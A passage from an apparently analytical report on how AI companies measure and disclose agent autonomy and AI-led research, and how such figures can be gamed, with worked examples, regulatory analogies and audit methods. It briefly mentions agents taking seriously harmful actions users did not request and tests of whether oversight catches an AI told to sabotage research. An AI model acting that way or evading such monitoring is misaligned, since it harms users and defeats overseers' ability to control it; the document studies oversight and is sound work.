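The rise in interruptions is only indirect evidence that they would. A newcomer can refuse a command at the permission prompt, so has less need to interrupt. Someone who refuses three commands and never interrupts may intervene more than someone who interrupts once. A fair comparison would count both refusals and interruptions per hour of agent time. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

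Not all interruptions are oversight either. About 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. If the same proportions apply to experienced users, they interrupted to supply context or corrections in about 3% of turns. Anthropic cautions that software is unusually easy to supervise in this way because people can test the results. In medicine or law, checking an agent's work may take considerable effort.

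Anthropic has some evidence from real use comparing manual approval with auto mode, which relies on an automated classifier instead. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap. The evidence also doesn't compare manual approval with an attentive person watching the agent.

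Companies could use logs they already hold to check, for each known mistake by an agent, whether the user interrupted before the harm occurred and how long after the first wrong step the interruption came. If experienced users are monitoring their agents, their interruptions should cluster shortly after mistakes.

An experiment would provide stronger evidence. Researchers could randomly assign comparable users either to approve every action or to watch and interrupt, then give both groups the same tasks with the same seeded faults. They would measure the share of faults each group stopped before the damage was done, since interrupting an agent doesn't help after it has deleted a database. With 200 faults per group, the experiment could distinguish a 14% success rate from a 25% one, because the 95% margin on the difference is about eight percentage points. It should include runs of several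 hours, when people who are only watching are most likely to turn to something else. If the watchers still stopped as many faults as the people approving each action, a fall in approvals would not by itself indicate weaker oversight.

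## Checking what the figure leaves out and when its definition changed

A company can label every task correctly, time every run accurately and count only genuine reviews, and still mislead readers because its figure covers only some of its agents. Presto left its off-site workers out of a count meant to show how often people stepped in, but omissions are seldom that blatant. Developers often exclude data to protect customers' privacy or because they can't collect it, and the missing data may come from where agents act most independently. Readers need to know which products, users and dates a figure covers, and whether that coverage has changed since the previous figure.

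### Five limits on published data

Anthropic has published more data on agent autonomy than most developers and describes many of the data's limits, so most of the examples come from its reports.

| Coverage choice | Stated or likely reason | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Turn lengths from interactive sessions only | Stated: in its own product, Anthropic can follow work from start to finish. It gives no reason for leaving out non-interactive use | Agents look less independent |
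| Agent count from one internal platform | Likely: feasibility | Too few agents, and perhaps too high a monitored share |
| Computing power from one week | Likely: feasibility | Could go either way |
| Small groups of similar actions dropped | Likely: privacy, since a rare task could identify a customer | Unusual uses disappear |
| Sampling by tool call instead of by deployment | Stated: no reliable way to link customers' requests | Human involvement looks rarer than in a typical deployment |

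Anthropic's figures on turn length cover interactive sessions, in which a person types instructions and can watch the agent work. They leave out runs that scripts or schedules start with nobody present. Anthropic's later study of 400,000 Claude Code sessions, from about 235,000 people, also leaves out these runs, so readers can infer little about agents that work in the background from agreement between the two studies.

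Anthropic's count of 30,000 agents running at once, all of them monitored, covers only its most-used internal platform. Suppose another 10,000 agents ran elsewhere in the company and a monitor checked half of their actions. If every agent took the same number of actions, the company-wide monitored share of actions would be 87.5% instead of 100%.

The one-week sample comes from the same release. According to Mint, safety work received about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI R&D between 13 and 20 July 2026, and about 12% of the part used for AI-driven R&D. Business Today reports that Anthropic considers these estimates conservative, but any large training run that week would have lowered the share for safety.

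Anthropic's Economic Index report of June 2026 shows how much the choice of dates can affect a figure. Personal use made up around 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Autonomy figures may vary in similar ways, for example if staff leave agents running overnight or before a product launch.

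Dropping small groups affects the extremes much more than the average. In its February study, Anthropic had Claude score the autonomy of individual tool calls from 1 to 10, grouped similar actions and published each group's average score. It left out groups with too few tool calls or customers. Suppose 950 of 1,000 tool calls are in large groups with a score of 4, and the other 50 are in small groups with a score of 8. Leaving out the small groups lowers the average only from 4.2 to 4.0, but it hides every highly autonomous use.

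The R&D Automation Index takes its list of tasks from written records, as IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains, so it probably underrepresents work that people seldom write about. That work could include a researcher's private thinking, which would make the index too high, or routine jobs that agents do without anyone discussing them, which would make it too low.

Readers can allow for an omission more easily when the publisher describes it. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted its assessment and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A company could similarly list the products and periods missing from an autonomy indicator and estimate how much agent time each accounts for.

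Including missing data can change a figure substantially. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz writes that adding Anthropic's recent unreleased models raises one estimate of the company's rate of progress from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times its earlier pace.

### When the growth is somewhere else

A figure that covers only one product can stay flat while the company's agents as a whole become much more independent. For example, users might delegate 20% of the work in a company's interactive product and 80% in its background-agent product, while the background-agent product grows from 10% to 30% of all use.

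| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive product's share of use | 90% | 70% |
| Background product's share of use | 10% | 30% |
| Delegated work, interactive product | 20% | 20% |
| Delegated work, background product | 80% | 80% |
| Delegated work, both products | 26% | 38% |

The overall share rises from 26% (0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80%) to 38% (0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 80%). A report on the interactive product alone would correctly give 20% both times but miss this 12-point rise.

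Something similar may have happened with real data. Anthropic's January 2026 Economic Index report found that automation on Claude.ai fell by four points between August and November 2025 but remained dominant among businesses using the API. If API use was growing faster than chat, automation across both could have risen. Readers would need to know the relative size of API and chat use to find out.

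### Splitting a change into two parts

When a company does publish each product's size, readers can separate changes in how people use each product from changes in which products they use. For each product, the calculation is:

within-product part = average share of use × change in delegated share

between-product part = average delegated share × change in share of use

Each average is the midpoint of the "before" and "after" values. Adding both parts across all products gives exactly the change in the overall figure. In the example, the within-product part is zero because neither product's delegated share changed. The between-product part is 20 × (−0.2) for the interactive product plus 80 × 0.2 for the background product, or −4 + 16 = 12 points.

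The split is most useful when the two parts have opposite signs. Suppose users of the interactive product also take closer control, so its delegated share falls from 20% to 15%. The overall share still rises, from 26% to 34.5%. The within-product part is 0.8 × (−5) = −4 points and the between-product part is 0.2 × (80 − 17.5) = 12.5 points, which add up to 8.5 points. A company that reported only on its interactive product could truthfully announce that delegation fell by five points over the same period.

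Anthropic used the same idea in June 2026 to compare products instead of dates. On a scale from 1 to 5, Claude had on average 0.37 points more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent product for general work. About two thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more in Claude Code when producing the same kind of output, and one third because they produced different things. For example, the median session that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork but a single human prompt in Claude Code. The gap was still 0.26 points when Anthropic compared only sessions that used its Sonnet models, so the choice of model does not fully explain it.

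A within-product change can still result from a shift between kinds of task or user, so the split's usefulness depends on the categories chosen. Companies may also be reluctant to reveal how much each product is used. They could publish the two parts of the change without the usage volumes, but outsiders would then have to trust the calculation.

### How new users lower an average

An influx of new users can make agents look less independent even if no existing user changes anything. Suppose 1,000 experienced users each run 50 sessions a month and let the agent work without manual approval in 40% of them. Another 1,000 people then join, each running ten sessions a month and letting the agent work without manual approval in 20%. The 40% and 20% rates are close to those Anthropic found for experienced and new users of Claude Code.

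The number of unattended sessions rises from 20,000 to 22,000, but their share of all sessions falls from 40% to 36.7% (22,000 of 60,000). If the company averages across users instead of sessions, the share falls to 30%, because a newcomer with ten sessions counts as much as a veteran with 50. Anthropic gives a similar influx of newcomers as one possible explanation for the fall in its longest turns in early 2026.

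Retailers deal with the same problem by reporting same-store sales, which leave out recently opened shops. An AI company could report a separate figure for people who used the product in both periods. This figure would have its own bias, because those users gain experience and tend to delegate more over time, while people who disliked the product have left. Publishing it next to the overall figure would show how much of a change came from newcomers.

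### Spotting a change of definition

A series break is a point where a change in definition or coverage makes earlier and later values incomparable. Companies usually mention such changes, but often in an appendix or footnote that news reports leave out. The most reliable way to find a break is to compare the unit, category rule, rater, population and dates in the earlier and later reports.

A change in definition can also show up in the numbers. A figure may jump in a single period while related measures, such as actions per instruction, hardly move. The number of tasks or sessions behind a percentage may change abruptly. A new report may also give a different value for an old date, which means the company has recalculated its past figures and should explain how.

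Many redefinitions are honest, and keeping an outdated definition can be worse than changing it. Anthropic changed its Economic Index in June 2026 because chat transcripts no longer captured how people used Claude. It replaced seven-day samples with continuous daily sampling, added a classifier for each conversation's output, and reported chat and Cowork together. The new data is better, but readers who compare the June figures with January's may mistake the effect of these changes for a change in behaviour.

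The same difficulty will arise with the R&D Automation Index, since Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly and AI research tasks will change. If agents make small experiments cheap, a lab may run thousands that nobody would have run before. Adding these to the task list could raise the AI-led share even if AI leads no more of the original work. Anthropic could avoid confusion by publishing one figure for the July 2026 tasks and another for the updated list.

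### Measuring the effect with an overlap period

A company can measure how much a new definition changes a figure by calculating the figure under both the old and new definitions for the same period. In this invented example, the company adopts a stricter definition of AI-led work in April and also recalculates the March figure under it.

| Month | Old definition | New definition |
|---|---|---|
| January | 20% | Not calculated |
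| February | 22% | Not calculated |
| March | 24% | 18% |
| April | Not calculated | 20% |

Without the second value for March, AI-led work would seem to have fallen from 24% to 20%. The overlap shows that the new definition lowered the March figure from 24% to 18%, and that AI-led work then rose to 20%.

Converting the January figure requires an assumption. January becomes 15% if the new definition always removes a quarter of the total, or 14% if it always removes six points. Recalculating February would help show which assumption is right, because February would be 16.5% under the first and 16% under the second. A result far from both would mean the effect varies from month to month, and the company should recalculate the whole series if it still has the records.

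One month of overlap is also weak protection against gaming. A company could change the definition when the change makes little difference to the figure, knowing that the kind of work the new definition excludes is about to grow. Publishing the old figure for several periods after the change would make this harder to hide.

### What the SEC expects when a metric changes

American securities regulation already has a workable rule for such changes. The SEC's *Commission Guidance on Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition* (2020) covers performance metrics, such as same-store sales, active users, staff turnover and energy consumption, that companies include in the part of their filings where management explains the results. The SEC generally expects a company to define each metric, explain how it calculates it, and say why it is useful to investors and how management uses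 it.

If the calculation or presentation changes, the company should consider disclosing four things, to the extent that they are material, meaning important to a reasonable investor:

- how the new method differs from the old one
- why the company changed it
- how the change affects both the current figures and those already published
- any other differences in method or results that matter for understanding the company's performance or prospects.

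If the change is significant enough, the company should also consider recalculating earlier figures. In the example above, it would publish the stricter definition and its reason for adopting it, state that the March figure is 18% instead of 24%, and recalculate the figures for January and February.

The guidance leaves companies considerable discretion, since they decide what is material and need only "consider" these disclosures. It also covers company filings, not the blog posts where most autonomy indicators have appeared. But its four items take little effort to provide, and readers can check any published figure against them. The SEC also says that published metrics should not differ materially from those management uses to run the business. If a laboratory's managers track one measure of autonomy and its public reports use another, readers should ask why.

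Netflix provided a good example of such a disclosure in January 2020, shortly before the SEC issued the guidance. The company had counted a household as watching a title if it finished at least 70% of a film or of one episode. It switched to counting any household that watched for at least two minutes, explaining that the old rule treated titles of different lengths unequally. Netflix told shareholders that the new figures were about 35% higher on average. The count for the documentary series *Our Planet* rose from 33 million households to 45 million, although the same people had watched it. Readers could convert older figures only roughly, because the effect probably differed between titles, but they could tell from the explanation that the increase came from the new definition and not from growth.

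### Self-driving cars in California

California's rules for testing self-driving cars are probably the closest regulatory analogy to an autonomy indicator, because they required companies to publish how often people had to take over from a machine. Under regulations from 2014, companies testing on public roads had to send the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) an annual report of miles driven and "disengagements", meaning times when the self-driving system was switched off because it had failed or because the test driver needed to take control immediately for safety.

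The second condition left companies to judge when safety had required a driver to step in. Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo, replayed interventions in a simulator to help decide. Apple initially counted disengagements far more broadly, then narrowed its definition in mid-2018 to "important" ones, which might otherwise have led to a safety problem or a traffic violation.

| Apple's test period | Miles driven | Reported interventions | Rate |
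|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 to June 2018 | 24,604 | 76,557 | About three per mile |
| July to November 2018 | 56,135 | 28 | One per 2,005 miles |

The rate fell by a factor of more than 6,000. Apple's cars may well have improved, but we can't tell from these figures by how much, because the two periods do not overlap. Apple did at least disclose the change. Comparisons between companies were also unreliable, because some tested on busy city streets and others on easier roads, which is another mix effect. The reports also covered only testing, so they left out miles driven in commercial service.

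Tesla remained largely outside the reporting system because of how it classified its technology. On the usual industry scale for driving automation, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5, a Level 2 car can steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver must supervise it constantly. California's testing rules applied only to systems above Level 2. Tesla reported 550 autonomous miles and 182 disengagements for 2016, but no autonomous miles for 2017. In late 2020 it told the DMV that the city-driving feature of its "Full Self-Driving" package was a Level 2 system, so customers' miles with it did not count.

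The classification had a basis, since Tesla told drivers to stay attentive and ready to take over. But Tesla benefited from describing the product to a regulator as driver assistance and to customers as "Full Self-Driving". In December 2025 the DMV adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's marketing of its driver-assistance features was misleading.

Newer rules rely less on companies' judgement of what counts as an intervention. The DMV's overhaul, first proposed in April 2025, replaces the annual disengagement report with reports on more specific events, including system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking. Hard braking is easier to define consistently because a car's sensors can measure it.

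Federal rules also reduce what a company gains by choosing a convenient category for its system. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report certain crashes involving either automated driving or Level 2 driver assistance, if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. In the first data on driver assistance, published in 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of 392 crashes. These counts can't be used to rank companies by safety, because the agency didn't have the miles driven with each system and Tesla's cars transmit crash data unusually well. But they made public crashes from a large amount of driving that California's disengagement reports had left out.

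## Designing indicators that are harder to game

California replaced disengagements, which depended on a company's judgement, with events that a sensor can record, such as hard braking. No single measurement captures AI autonomy, because an agent can work alone for hours under good supervision, or stop every ten minutes for an approval that someone clicks without thinking. A specification therefore needs several indicators, chosen so that falsifying one changes another.

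### Five indicators

The set below turns the checks on labels, run lengths, human oversight and coverage into definitions, and adds a measure of resources.

| Indicator | Unit | Rule | Rater | Population | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unattended time | Hour of active agent time | A stretch ends only at a substantive human input. Restarts, handovers and subagents keep the run's identifier | Logs for the time; a classifier tested against outsiders' labels for the inputs | All agents doing AI R&D for the company, including suppliers' agents | Share of agent time in stretches of over ten minutes, one hour and four hours |
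| Automation levels | Task on a list published in advance | Epoch AI's AL0 to AL5, with written rulings on borderline cases | The company's rater, corrected by outsiders who rate a random sample | All AI R&D work, including suppliers' work | Share of work at each of the six levels, weighted by hours |
| Fault-catching rate | One seeded fault | A person stops the fault before it could do harm | The outsider who planted it | Everything the company counts as a substantive human input | Share caught, with its margin of error, and share of sound requests refused |
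| Coverage | Hour of agent time | The hour belongs to an identified run and counts towards the first two indicators | Infrastructure staff, from records of computing jobs | Every agent hour in those records | Share covered, with a list of what is missing |
| Agent compute | Unit of computing power | The company uses it to run models for its own research, rather than for training or experiments | Finance staff, from billing records | All computing power used for AI R&D | Share of the total, and growth in the amount |

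Anthropic's September release partly overlaps with the set of indicators above. It reports measures of how much of the company's R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how the company allocates computing power. The set above adds tests of whether the figures are complete and whether the oversight works.

The set excludes staff surveys because people find it hard to judge how much AI contributes to their own work. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to similar surveys. Chan and colleagues add that staff may overrate a new tool at first and underrate it once they take it for granted. Interviews can still help readers understand a figure, which is why Thomas and Uminsky recommend publishing qualitative accounts alongside metrics.

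### Pairing indicators

Suppose a company's agents work 10,000 hours a month, 6,000 in an interactive product and 4,000 in the background. Stretches of over an hour without substantive human input make up 20% of the interactive time and 70% of the background time, or 40% overall. AI leads 10% of the interactive work and 50% of the background work, or 26% overall. Staff do 1,000 substantive reviews a month and catch 60% of deliberately planted faults.

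The company wants its agents to look more closely supervised, so it adds a one-click confirmation for every hour of those long stretches, 4,000 clicks in all. If it counts the clicks as substantive input, the share of time in long stretches drops from 40% to zero. But the outside tester plants faults in proportion among all the inputs that the company counts. If people catch only 5% of faults when they click through a confirmation, the fault-catching rate falls to 16%:

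(1,000 × 60% + 4,000 × 5%) / 5,000 = 16%

The company can keep its 60% by not counting the clicks, but then its unattended time goes back to 40%. It faces this trade-off only because both indicators use the same definition of substantive input. If the definitions differed, the company could count clicks when measuring time and leave them out when measuring faults.

The same pairing helps against a company that wants to look more autonomous. A tester who planted errors in Presto's drive-through orders would have seen the off-site workers, whom the company did not count, correct some of those errors.

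Detecting relabelling requires a different second figure, unattended time published separately for each automation level. If the company labels delegated tasks as collaboration, their long unattended stretches will count towards the collaboration figure. Suppose long stretches make up 90% of AI-led time in the example, which implies a share of about 22% for the rest of the work. If the company then relabels a quarter of its AI-led work, the share for the rest rises to about 28%. A rise of that size would justify questions but could have an innocent cause, so outsiders would still have to re-rate a sample.

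Thomas and Uminsky cite Andrew Likierman's advice in *Harvard Business Review* that several metrics are much harder to game at once than a single one. His example is the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria, including quality of work and mentoring. Thomas and Uminsky also warn against combining metrics into one score. In the example, the clicks improve unattended time by 40 percentage points and worsen the fault-catching rate by 44, so a simple average of the two would worsen by just two points and hide both large changes.

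### Fixing the rules before the data arrive

A company that chooses its counting rule after seeing the data can calculate the figure several ways and publish the most convenient result. To prevent this, it can publish the task list, the rulings on borderline cases, the rater model and the weighting under a version number before the reporting period begins. Any amendment then applies from the next period, with an overlap so that readers can compare the two versions. For example, when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it already had a standard rule for scoring cheating, so readers knew which of its three estimates was the regular one.

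However, fixed rules go out of date because AI research changes quickly. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, called the "fraction of work done by AIs" a relatively useless measure because having AIs changes what work a company does. Epoch AI gives the example of memos, which human researchers write to summarise their findings. AI systems may have other ways to communicate with each other, and a fixed list of tasks would then include one that no longer matters. Epoch AI also accepts that future systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, and a list based on today's jobs would then miss most of their work.

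The company could limit the distortion from an outdated task list by revising it every year and reporting one year of figures on both the old list and the new one. It could also state what percentage of agent time falls outside both lists. If that percentage grows from 5% to 30%, readers know that the list no longer describes the work, even if the AI-led share looks stable.

### Taking category decisions away from the company

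An independent body, rather than the company, could decide where AL3 ends and AL4 begins. It would rule on borderline cases and update its rulings as new cases come up. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies hire outside organisations to collect the data under standard protocols, for instance by surveying researchers.

Some measures don't use categories. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text in data kept out of its training. Lower values are better. On OpenAI's main evaluation dataset, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8. Calculating perplexity doesn't require anyone to judge who led a task. But it tracks the progress of models rather than their autonomy, and a company could have an excellent model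 that its staff always supervise. Companies can also compare their values only if they all use the same text, so someone still has to decide which text to use.

### Publishing distributions and levels

If a company must publish figures for every automation level and for several cut-offs for unattended time, it can't pick the one statistic that suits its audience. Full distributions also show where work has moved. If AL4's share falls by four percentage points and AL3's rises by four in the same quarter, readers know to ask about the boundary between those two levels.

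Reports that only state whether a figure is below a threshold hide its actual level. Two companies that both report that AI leads less than 25% of their research may have true shares of 5% and 24.9%. If they have to disclose the actual share, readers can spot a company that stays just under the threshold quarter after quarter.

Reporting levels can discourage companies from reporting results much better than required. Thomas and Uminsky describe this problem in their summary of Bevan and Hood's work on Soviet production targets. A factory that far exceeded its target could expect a higher one the next year, so "a wise director fulfils the plan 105%, but never 125%". An AI company that reports 15% under a limit of 25% may fear that the regulator will lower the limit to 15%, so it may prefer to report 24%. A regulator could reduce this fear by setting thresholds several years ahead and promising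 not to base them on any one company's reports.

### GovAI's 14 metrics

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, published the most detailed proposal for measuring the automation of AI R&D. It sets out 14 metrics in four groups. Five come from experiments, such as tests of AI on research tasks and of whether a company's oversight would catch an AI told to sabotage its work. Two come from staff surveys. Three track daily operations: how researchers spend their time, how many defects AI-generated work contains, and how often AI systems try to subvert the research. The remaining four are the company's headcount, its use of computing power, its spending, and a list of what AI systems may do without approval.

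Chan and colleagues discuss gaming only briefly. They note that companies could understate automation "for fear of government intervention" and that outsiders would find the figures hard to verify. Staff might play down AI's part in important decisions to protect their reputations, and a permission list may require human approval that is perfunctory in practice. The paper proposes that independent third parties corroborate the results, as some already do for benchmarks.

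They did not rank the metrics by resistance to gaming, but three of them look hard to move by relabelling tasks.

| Metric | Why relabelling a task leaves it unchanged | What else can move it | Sensitivity, as Chan and colleagues rate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher time | Software records what people do on screen, and a person has only so many hours | New priorities; thinking away from the screen | Low to moderate |
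| Distribution of computing power | Every job uses chips that the company already tracks to control costs | More efficient models; logging an agent's job as an experiment | High |
| Capital share, or computing costs as a share of R&D spending | It comes from invoices and payroll | Larger training runs; chip prices; waste | Moderate |

All three rely on records that companies keep, or could keep, for other purposes, and each has a total that limits what a company can claim. For example, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any one time on its main internal platform, or about five million agent-hours a week. If 1,000 researchers (an invented number) each spent ten hours a week directing and checking them, each agent-hour would get an average of about seven seconds of human attention. Such a company could hardly claim that people closely directed most of its agents' work. Some agents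 may have been waiting, so the comparison should use active time.

A measure can be hard to game and still be uninformative. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on R&D, including $7 billion on computing, so its capital share is 70%. It then adds a $3 billion training run, which raises the capital share to 77% (10/13) even though AI does no more of the research than before. Chan and colleagues suggest reading capital share alongside how computing power is divided among uses. If the company spends $1.4 billion on running its own research agents both before and after adding the training run, their share of computing costs falls from 20% to 14%, which shows that training caused the rise in capital share.

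Because of this ambiguity, the set of five uses agent compute rather than capital share. Agent compute is still an indirect measure, because a more efficient model can do the same work with less computing power. Raj reports that Anthropic makes a similar point about safety research, which can take a lot of time without needing as much computing power as training a frontier model.

### Trying the tactics on the set

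The table applies each tactic to the same invented company, which uses 20% of its R&D computing power to run agents. It shows the figures before outsiders re-rate any tasks.

| Tactic | Time in stretches of over an hour | AI-led share | Seeded faults caught | Coverage | Agent compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 26% | 60% | 100% | 20% |
| Relabel a quarter of AI-led work as collaborative | 40% | 19.5% | 60% | 100% | 20% |
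| Split runs by restarting agents, but keep the identifiers | 40% | 26% | 60% | 100% | 20% |
| Count 4,000 token confirmations as substantive input | 0% | 26% | 16% | 100% | 20% |
| Leave out background agents, or drop their identifiers | 20% | 10% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Relabel, and add quick reviews tuned to the test | 0% | 19.5% | 60% | 100% | 20% |
| Move background agents to an outside supplier and leave them out | 20% | 10% | 60% | 100% | 13% |

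Splitting runs has no effect on the figures as long as the identifiers are kept. Token confirmations and selective coverage each improve one or two figures but visibly worsen another. Relabelling by itself changes only the AI-led share and worsens no other figure in the table, so catching it depends on the outside raters and the breakdown of unattended time by level.

The checks fail to catch the gaming in the last two rows. In the quick-review case, staff learn what the seeded faults look like and spend 30 seconds looking for them once an hour. They catch as many seeded faults as before but may miss most real ones. Because the log now shows regular human involvement, outside raters may also accept the relabelled tasks as collaborative. The reviews take about 33 hours of staff time a month (4,000 × 30 seconds). A record of researchers' time would show how short the reviews are, and a tester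 who kept changing the type of fault would make it harder for staff to tailor their reviews to the seeded faults.

Moving work to a supplier is harder to detect because the figures are all consistent. Agent compute falls from 20% to 13%, as it would if the company had really delegated less. The specification includes suppliers' agents, but the company's computing records do not list them, so coverage stays at 100%. The supplier's invoices would be the best lead. A rule that made companies report payments for outside research, along with the agent time behind them, would largely fix this.

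### Should the criteria be secret?

A company can tune its reviews to a test only if it knows the criteria, which is an argument for keeping some of them secret. In 1830 Jeremy Bentham argued that civil service candidates would study the whole syllabus if they could not tell which part the examiners would choose. Bevan and Hood made the same case for England's hospitals in 2004, calling for more randomness in the government's performance assessments at the expense of transparency.

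*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) examines when uncertainty about how tasks will be weighted reduces gaming. In its model, an employer wants a worker to balance effort between two tasks, but only the worker knows which is easier. If the employer announces the weight of each task, the worker games the scheme by concentrating on the easier one. The employer can instead draw up two pay formulas, each favouring a different task, and commit to choosing between them at random. A worker who dislikes risk will then put effort into both tasks as insurance.

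The employer must pay such a worker more to accept the uncertainty. Ederer and colleagues prove that some transparent contract does better than the secret one if the worker has no private knowledge, if the worker is not risk-averse enough, or if the employer gains too little from balanced effort. The secret contract does better in other cases, such as when the worker only slightly prefers one task to the other.

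AI companies partly fit the model. They know far better than any regulator whether their labels or their reviews would be cheaper to neglect, and the public needs both to be sound. But a large, wealthy company may fear an unlucky draw less than an individual worker does, which would weaken the effect. The result is also theoretical, and the model includes only two tasks.

Published criteria have advantages that the model leaves out. Outsiders can repeat a calculation only if they know the rule, and companies can fairly object to penalties under a rule they could not read. Even if the criteria are secret, a company assessed every year will work out much of what the assessors look for. A newcomer will not, so secrecy could favour established companies.

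The dispute is over which parts of an indicator to keep secret. The worker in the model knows both pay formulas but not the result of the draw. The model therefore supports publishing definitions and choosing unpredictably what to check, and offers little support for keeping the definitions secret. *Towards AI Transparency and Accountability*, by Buckley, Byrne and colleagues, recommends something similar for automated tests of AI systems. Regulators would keep a public, versioned catalogue of standard measures, and companies would know the goals and structure of each assessment but not its content. The ARC-AGI reasoning tests already work this way.

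A regulator could publish every definition used in the autonomy indicators but conceal which tasks outsiders will re-rate, which weeks they will examine and which faults they will plant. Suppose a company rates 800 tasks below AL4, including 60 AI-led tasks that it has relabelled. An outsider who draws 50 of the 800 at random has a 98% chance of including at least one of the 60, and will find about four on average. If the company knew in advance which 50 the outsider would draw, it could label those correctly and leave the rest mislabelled. A few corrections by the outsider would not prove gaming, because honest raters also disagree. No known trial has tested this approach on autonomy indicators, so its effect on company behaviour remains a prediction.

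### What the set would cost

The most direct drawback for staff is the loss of privacy. Chan and colleagues propose measuring researchers' time with software that uses AI to categorise what is on a person's screen, and they expect employees to object. Reporting only totals for large teams would protect individuals, but an auditor would still need some access to the detailed records to check the totals.

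Companies also worry that disclosure will help competitors. OpenAI acknowledges that publishing its perplexity figures shows rivals more clearly where it stands, but it decided that the need for shared safety measures mattered more. CSET describes a two-tier system in which the government receives sensitive details and the public gets a more general report. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some metrics confidentially, including the distribution of computing power and capital share, and perhaps publish only industry-wide figures. This would weaken the motive to game, since no company would gain much from a better industry average. But it would also hide gaming, because if one of five equally weighted companies understated its figure by ten points, the average would fall by only two.

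Some indicators take much more work to report than others. Chan and colleagues rate capital share as highly feasible because companies already keep the accounts, and compute distribution as moderately to highly feasible. They rate the feasibility of testing a company's oversight systems as low to moderate, since someone has to build a realistic copy of the working environment. A small developer might therefore report only coverage and agent compute each quarter, and run seeded tests once a year.

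A legal duty could also reduce what companies share informally. Some participants in CSET's workshop who had worked in government praised companies' willingness to talk to agencies. Strict requirements could give lawyers more say over what their companies share, and could keep indicators in use after research has made them outdated. A law could avoid the second problem by requiring a set of indicators and leaving the definitions to a body that can update them.

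Rotating the indicators would make trends hard to follow. If a regulator published two of the five each year, chosen at random, each indicator would have a 16% chance of appearing in both of two successive years, so on average readers could compare fewer than one of the five with the year before. Companies could instead report all five every year while the regulator rotated which ones it checked closely.

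The largest risk is turning an indicator into the wrong kind of rule. A law that required human approval for every action would produce an approval rate of 100%, but people would very probably click "approve" on many actions without reviewing them. It would also leave less time for each decision at a company such as Anthropic, where The Next Web reports that human code review is already the bottleneck.

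A requirement to catch a minimum share of seeded faults would be better, because a company could meet it with fewer, more careful reviews. But companies would treat this as a target too, and train their reviewers on the kinds of fault they expected. The rule would stay useful only as long as testers could invent faults that reviewers had not seen before.

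## Auditing a disclosed figure from inside the firm

Several of the designs above depend on records that only the company holds, including raw logs, computing bills and suppliers' invoices. An auditor who can see these records can recalculate a published figure from them instead of judging whether it looks plausible. Auditors should interview staff last, because if they start with the staff's account, they may adopt the staff's view of what the figure covers before seeing any record that contradicts it.

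### From the definition to the interviews

The auditor first obtains the definition that applied when the company calculated the figure, along with earlier versions and the messages in which staff discussed each change. These records show whether the company changed a category before or after it saw the results.

Public documents can supply part of this history. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) compared three versions of a paragraph in Anthropic's IPO filing. On 26 October the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it removed a sentence saying it had designated none of its current models as exceeding a threshold in its safety policy. An auditor inside the company could ask what prompted each edit.

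Next, the auditor draws a new sample from the raw logs. A sample the company selects may leave out awkward records, perhaps only because its export tool skips crashed runs. The auditor should also compare the number of records with a separate count. If the computing cluster's register lists 10,000 agent jobs and the logs hold 9,200, the auditor has to find the other 800, because a sample of the 9,200 can't show what the missing records contain.

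Outsiders then re-rate the sampled records without seeing the company's labels, which gives the error rates needed to correct the published share.

The auditor also recomputes the figure from the company's full dataset by following the published rule. If the company reported 26% and the auditor gets 29%, the company probably took a step it did not describe, such as dropping every task shorter than ten minutes.

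An auditor can also check the figure against records that the company keeps for other purposes. Suppose the logs show 600,000 agent-hours in a month, and a typical agent-hour costs $4 in computing. The bill for running agents should then be about $2.4 million. If it is $4 million, the logs may be missing about 400,000 hours, although the agents may also have cost more per hour than the auditor assumed. The auditor can also use staff time records to detect inflated oversight, such as a claim of 5,000 hours of human review in a month when the reviewers worked only 3,000.

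By the time of the interviews, the auditor can ask about specific discrepancies. The auditor should choose whom to interview and include the people who assigned the labels as well as the managers who presented the result.

Staff estimates of how much AI helps them are much weaker evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the informal Slack polls behind such estimates very weak evidence. Staff had answered with little effort, and a gain for one person does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. For example, if coding takes up half of a project's time and AI makes it 12 times as fast, the project finishes about 1.8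 times as fast.

The question's wording can also be ambiguous. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines an earlier claim of a fourfold productivity gain. On one straightforward reading, the claim means that Anthropic would do just as well if its technical staff had no AI but worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. The post describes a gain of that size as very unlikely.

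### How many records to check

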